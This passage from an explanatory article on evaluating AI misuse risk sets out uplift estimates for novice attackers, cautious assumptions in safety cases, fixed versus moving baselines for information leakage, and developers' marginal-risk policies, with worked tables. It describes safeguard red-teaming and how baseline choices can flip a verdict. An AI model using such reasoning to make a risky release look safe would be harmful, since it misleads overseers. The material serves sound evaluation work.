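| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with it unrestricted | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
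| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 0.86% | 0.43% |

Safeguards reduce the average uplift from 0.73 to 0.30 percentage points, and all of the remaining uplift comes from the tenth of novices who persist for a year. If a fifth persisted that long and fewer quit after a month, the uplift would double to 0.60. The result depends heavily on the most persistent novices, who are also the hardest to study in a trial.

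At its core, the method averages over attackers' effort and multiplies the result by the expected number of attempts and the expected damage. Clymer and colleagues add caution through the inputs. They assume that the people who test the safeguards are on average more competent than real novices, have at least the same resources and are paid for success. The testers can also work through the test requests in any order, while a real novice would need answers in a useful order. The developer uses an upper bound for the number of requests a novice can benefit from each day.

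The testers' own prior is another choice. In the most realistic version, testers don't know the correct answers and are penalized for each wrong submission. In the most cautious version, they know the answers beforehand and can tell when the assistant has made a mistake, as an expert might. Clymer and colleagues' main example falls between these two, with testers who don't know the answers but can submit several attempts without a penalty.

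A high estimate of what novices can do unaided makes the assistant look safer, because the method subtracts it from the estimate of what they can do with the assistant. Choosing a high unaided estimate out of caution therefore has the opposite effect. The cautious choice is a low estimate of success without the assistant and a high estimate of success with it. Similarly, when the final belief is fixed, a higher prior makes the estimated leakage smaller.

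Cautious choices also multiply, so if a developer doubles each of five factors to be safe, the estimated risk is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

These cautious assumptions apply only to attackers who fit the definition, so they would not account for the added risk if the assistant also helped trained specialists. The safety case therefore rests on a separate claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. Expert assessment of capability tests has to support that claim.

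The choice of attacker also affects how fast the developer must react. Clymer and colleagues assume novices who need a long time to do harm, so their simulated risk takes three months to cross the limit. They therefore allow the developer one month to fix a serious failure of the safeguards. An attacker who needed only a few days of help would leave the developer no time to respond, and they do not resolve that case.

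### Fixed and moving baselines

A prior also depends on the date of the tools it assumes people have. OpenAI assumes a novice with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic assumes a well-resourced team with the AI models available in 2023. Anthropic's novice threshold doesn't specify a date. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk from deploying the assistant with the existing level of risk if the developer doesn't deploy it, so their baseline changes as other tools improve.

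The next table shows five models released one after another, each freely available by the time the next is released. Before the first release, a beginner's belief in the correct answer was 0.25. The moving baseline is the belief a beginner could already reach with the previous model.

| Release | Final belief | IIL from the moving baseline, nats | IIL from the fixed baseline of 0.25, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
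| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 1.27 |

Together, the five models take the beginner from ignorance to near-certainty. Yet with a limit of 0.2 nats, every release passes when measured against the moving baseline, and the last one looks the safest. Adding up the moving-baseline figures only partly corrects this, because they come to 0.80 nats and the true total is 1.27.

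The fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose a sixth model also leaves the beginner at 0.95. Measured against the fixed baseline, it leaks 1.27 nats, but withholding it would protect nobody, because the beginner could have learned the same from the fifth model. Once every new model is far over the limit, a developer can't use the fixed figure to decide which to withhold.

The two baselines are useful for different decisions. A government deciding whether to strengthen its defences needs to know how much more attackers can do now than in 2021, whichever model they learned it from, while a developer deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what difference withholding it would make. Evaluators who have kept the earlier control results can publish both figures with little extra work.

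Developers have a stake in this choice. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. In 2026 the company dropped that general promise, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

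That argument has some merit for a single company, but it can fail when every company uses it. Each developer takes its rivals' releases as given, so they all release and create a total risk that they could have avoided by acting together. The moving column shows how this would look to one company, with no single release seeming to matter much.

Anthropic's policy sets some limits on the marginal-risk argument. If the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how this affected its decision. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major part. The company also says it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's commitment to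 maintain existing protections against chemical and biological misuse doesn't depend on competitors.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, the company must confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

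What belongs in a moving baseline depends largely on which risks count as unavoidable. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it belongs in the baseline, but a competitor can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. A developer has even more control over its own earlier models, and shouldn't discount the help a new model gives attackers because the earlier ones already help them.

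### Reporting how far the verdict moves

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a new model leaks less than 0.5 nats on a hazardous question. A useful report would state its assumptions as well as the result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with a science degree and no training in the specialty |
| Resources | Two weeks, $30,000 and a search engine |
| Baseline date | Models that anyone could download on 1 December 2026 |
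| Prior | 0.30, from 15 correct answers in a control group of 50 |
| Final belief | 0.80, from 40 correct answers in a group of 50 with the new model |
| Measure | IIL, from before the first reply to the end of the conversation |
| Result | 0.78 nats, above the limit |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats each group's score as everyone's belief in the correct answer. The evaluator can then work out how far the prior would have to move to reverse the verdict. Setting IIL equal to a limit ε and solving for the prior gives

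p₀ = p₁ e^(−ε / p₁)

With a final belief of 0.80 and a leakage limit of 0.5 nats, the break-even prior is 0.43, and the model is over the limit if the true prior is lower. The control group's 95% interval for the prior runs from 0.18 to 0.45, so the verdict would change only if the true prior were near the top of that range. The final belief is uncertain too, but even at 0.66, the bottom of its interval, the leakage would be 0.52 nats, which is still over the limit.

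Other changes of prior matter more than sampling error.

| Assumption | Prior | Final belief | IIL, nats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Over |
| Bottom of the control group's interval | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.19 | Over |
| Top of the control group's interval | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.46 | Under |
| Baseline fixed at the tools of 2021 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.66 | Over |
| Baseline includes a competitor's hosted model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.23 | Under |
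| Specialist who reads the same replies | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.14 | Under |

The specialist's row keeps the evidence fixed instead of the final belief. Moving from 0.30 to 0.80, as the novice did, implies evidence with a strength of 9.3, and the same evidence moves the specialist from 0.85 to 0.98. The other rows all describe the same novice, whose final belief the trial measured, so only the prior changes between them.

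A reader can now see which disagreements affect the decision. Someone who thinks the control group was slightly unlucky will probably still reject the model, while anyone who counts the competitor's hosted model as part of the baseline will accept it, but must argue that no one can control the competitor's model. A developer that published only the 0.23 would have decided for the reader whether to count the hosted model.
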